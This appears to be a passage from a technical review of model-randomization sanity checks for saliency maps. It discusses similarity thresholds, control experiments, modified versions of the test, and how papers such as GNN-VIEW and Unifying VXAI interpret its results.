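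People who say a method fails usually mean that its maps changed too little, and judging that requires a threshold. *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts explanation metrics into 41 groups, notes that few of these metrics come with a threshold.

No single cutoff works for all similarity scores. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their reporting checklist with an example that passes because its maps have a cosine similarity below 0.1 to maps made under random weights. (The model in the example is a set of decision trees, which have split points and leaf values instead of layers of weights, so it is unclear what one would randomize.) The results in *qZACH-ViT* show how this cutoff works on real maps from six methods, before and after complete randomization, for four images from each of seven medical datasets.

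| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's built-in maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

With a cutoff of 0.1, no method passes by cosine similarity, while five of the six pass by rank correlation. IG has the lowest cosine similarity but the second-highest overlap. *qZACH-ViT* also uses a fourth measure, which compares the maps as probability distributions. The paper calls IG the most clearly sensitive method under all four measures, but its figures support this for only two.

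A better starting point is the score that unrelated maps would get. For the overlap this is 0.10, because a tenth of one map's top patches will land in the other map's top tenth by chance. For cosine similarity it can be very high. If two unrelated maps have no negative values, and the standard deviation of each is c times its mean, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + c²)

Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a c of about 0.58, so two such maps score 0.75. Two unrelated maps with c = 0.2 score 0.96. So the built-in maps could score 0.963 with nothing in common except fairly even brightness.

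Requiring similarity to fall to chance level would be too strict, however, because correct maps for the original and randomized networks can share structure. Similarity must at least fall below the level found between two runs of the same method on the same network, since a smaller drop could reflect variation between runs rather than a response to the weights. A reasonable threshold lies between these two values, and several controls can narrow the range.

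### Controls for the network and the image

The control that needs the least compute is to report the change in the logits alongside the change in the maps. It takes only a forward pass through each network and reveals cases where the function barely changed. For instance, the plots that Binder and colleagues made for ResNet-34 could be reduced to one logit correlation per image.

Accuracy is too coarse for this purpose. In the ImageNet experiments of *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accuracy fell to about 0.001, the chance level for 1,000 classes, as soon as one layer was randomized, whether randomization started at the top or the bottom of the network. But the maps changed much less when it started at the top. Logits have a similar weakness in a top-down cascade, because a random output layer scrambles them immediately.

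Covering the same patches for both networks and correlating the resulting changes in the logit would be more informative. This correlation estimates how similar two correct maps should be, at least for methods meant to predict the effect of removing parts of the image. With a 14 × 14 grid of patches, this takes 197 forward passes per network for each image. The result depends on what fills the covered patches.

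Another control compares maps from two independently randomized networks. These networks share no training, so any similarity comes from the image, the architecture or the method. *GNN-VIEW* makes this comparison for a weather model, using five random networks and the trained one. In its main example, a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the random networks' IG maps were always more similar to each other than to the trained network's maps. Training had changed the maps more than redrawing the random weights did. The results were similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for 50 with especially large errors. *GNN-VIEW* compares the maps using ordinary correlation rather than rank correlation, which their many near-zero values would inflate.

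This control requires little more than a few extra sets of random weights, but it does not determine the threshold by itself. An edge detector gives a similarity of 1 in both comparisons. IG on MNIST would give about 0.4 in both if the tester leaves out the black pixels and ignores the signs, even though its maps do respond to the weights. When the two similarities are equal, the tester still has to judge whether they are too high.

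The same idea works for partial randomization, with two sets of random upper layers on the same trained lower layers. Binder and colleagues' five partly randomized versions of VGG-16 would allow this comparison.

Comparing each map with its input can expose a method that merely copies the input. In *GNN-VIEW*, the spatial patterns of IG's maps had almost no correlation with the input. But when *GNN-VIEW* ranked whole input fields, such as temperature at one altitude and time, the fields with large values also tended to get large attributions. A deletion test helped explain this. When each of the 166 fields was removed in turn, IG's attributions predicted the change in the forecast better than the size of the field's values did.

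This follow-up is needed because a correct map can look exactly like the input. For example, IG with a baseline of zero returns x itself for f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Resemblance to the input therefore warrants investigation but isn't grounds for failing the method.

### Controls for noise and for unchanged parts

Adding a map of random numbers to the comparison shows what score a useless method would get. This takes almost no compute, since the random map needs no network. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* included one and found that in some settings it ranked above ε-LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, though by small margins. This control shows that noise improves a score, but not how much of a particular method's low similarity is due to noise.

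Binder and colleagues propose two further controls for the parts of a network that randomization leaves unchanged. One excludes the pixels that the lower layers don't use. The tester explains the activations of the last trained layer and measures similarity only on the pixels with nonzero scores. If a fifth of the pixels score zero, this would lower the rank correlation of otherwise unrelated positive scores from 0.48 to 0.

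Those pixels are hard to find. Using an attribution method to identify them is circular if that same method is being tested. Changing each pixel and checking whether the lower layers respond would avoid the circularity, but it takes many more forward passes. Few pixels will have exactly no effect, so the tester also needs a cutoff. In a cascading test, the set of excluded pixels changes as more layers are randomized, which makes scores at different depths harder to compare.

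The other proposal is to test only the part of the map that comes through the randomized weights, leaving out what passes through the skip connections. This prevents a large unchanged component from hiding a real response to the randomization. It works for gradients and LRP, which can be computed separately for different paths through a network, but not for methods such as LIME and RISE, which use only the network's outputs.

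The separation is also complicated in deep networks. ResNet-34 has 16 blocks, and a signal can go through or around each one, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes. Half of these routes go around any given block. An explanation that excludes them covers only part of the network, but users normally want the whole network explained.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that both refinements must be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal. That is a serious drawback, because much of the original test's appeal is that it needs only a network and a saliency method. None of these controls addresses the choice of images either. Yona and Greenfeld's comparison across tasks is more relevant to that problem.

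### Modified versions of the test

Bottom-up randomization starts with the layer nearest the image, so no trained lower layers remain to preserve structure. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested it on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Compared with the top-down order, SSIM fell faster, the methods' scores were closer together, and the maps from GBP and α1β0 changed much more. But this order also hides the fault critics had found in those methods, because the maps from a method that used only the first layer and ignored everything above it would change at the first step.

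The smoothed test reduces noise by averaging each network's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image. If a fifth of a map's variance is signal and the noise is independent between copies, averaging raises the signal's share to about 93%. However, the test requires 50 times as many maps and no longer evaluates the map that a user would see. It also makes less sense for SmoothGrad, which already averages in this way.

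The efficient test replaces the similarity score with the rise in a map's complexity after complete randomization. It sorts each map's values into 100 bins and measures how evenly they are spread using the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. The score is

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

A positive score means the random network's map is more complex, which counts as good. A method that always returns noise scores about 0, so noise no longer gives it an advantage.

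However, entropy ignores where the values are. The maps (5, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 5) have the same entropy, so the score is 0, although their correlation is −0.89. The test can also penalize a correct answer. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP gave constant maps for a random ResNet-50, and a constant map has an entropy of 0, which produces the lowest possible score, −1.

The efficient test ranked GBP above the gradient-based methods, reversing the 2018 ranking. This reversal may only reflect the extra photographic detail in GBP's maps for random networks.

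*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also measured the reliability of all three versions, using the original test's scores for complete randomization. A reliable test should give similar results after trivial changes to the images or weights and different results after disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 settings and was never the most reliable version. The best version in each setting scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and many of the differences were smaller than the standard deviations. The modifications seem to help a little, but they do not make the scores dependable enough for a ranking.

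### How recent papers interpret the test

*Unifying VXAI* counts the test as a measure of fidelity, which is too generous because uninformative maps can pass. The review also places the test among the metrics that alter the model, which is more accurate. It says that such metrics can benchmark a method but do not show how good an explanation is in the setting where people use it.

*GNN-VIEW* draws the distinction more clearly. It uses "sensitivity" for the response to the learned parameters, which it tests by randomization, and "faithfulness" for agreement with the model's input-output behaviour, which it tests by deletion. A method can therefore do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

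Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient. They are right that it is not sufficient, but their claim that it is necessary is too strong. They say that a map should change substantially when random values replace the weights, either layer by layer or in a cascade, and that a map that does not change is not explaining the model. However, the correct maps for two networks can be similar or even identical. The claim also fits poorly with their own remark that results depend on the implementation, architecture and dataset.

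A weaker version does hold. Let d be a distance between maps. For the trained network f and the randomized network g, let C be the correct map, M the method's map, and e the distance between the two. By the triangle inequality,

e_f + e_g ≥ d(C_f, C_g) − d(M_f, M_g)

If the correct maps for the two models are 10 units apart and the method's maps are identical, the method's two errors must add up to at least 10. If the correct maps are only 1 unit apart, that minimum falls to 1. How serious a fail is therefore depends on the distance between the correct maps, which the original test does not measure.

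The inequality also does not show which map is wrong. The map of the trained network could be exactly correct, with all the error in the map of the random one. Passing is therefore not necessary for a single map of a trained network to be correct, but it is necessary for a method that has to work on both networks, provided their correct maps clearly differ. Debugging requires such a method because the user does not know in advance whether the weights are sound.

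Sarpong and Commey's checklist includes a more defensible rule, that a method largely insensitive to a model's parameters should not, by itself, support strong claims about that model's reasoning. A researcher could still use such a method to find important regions of a photograph, but would need separate evidence from the trained network, such as an occlusion test, to show that the model relies on them.
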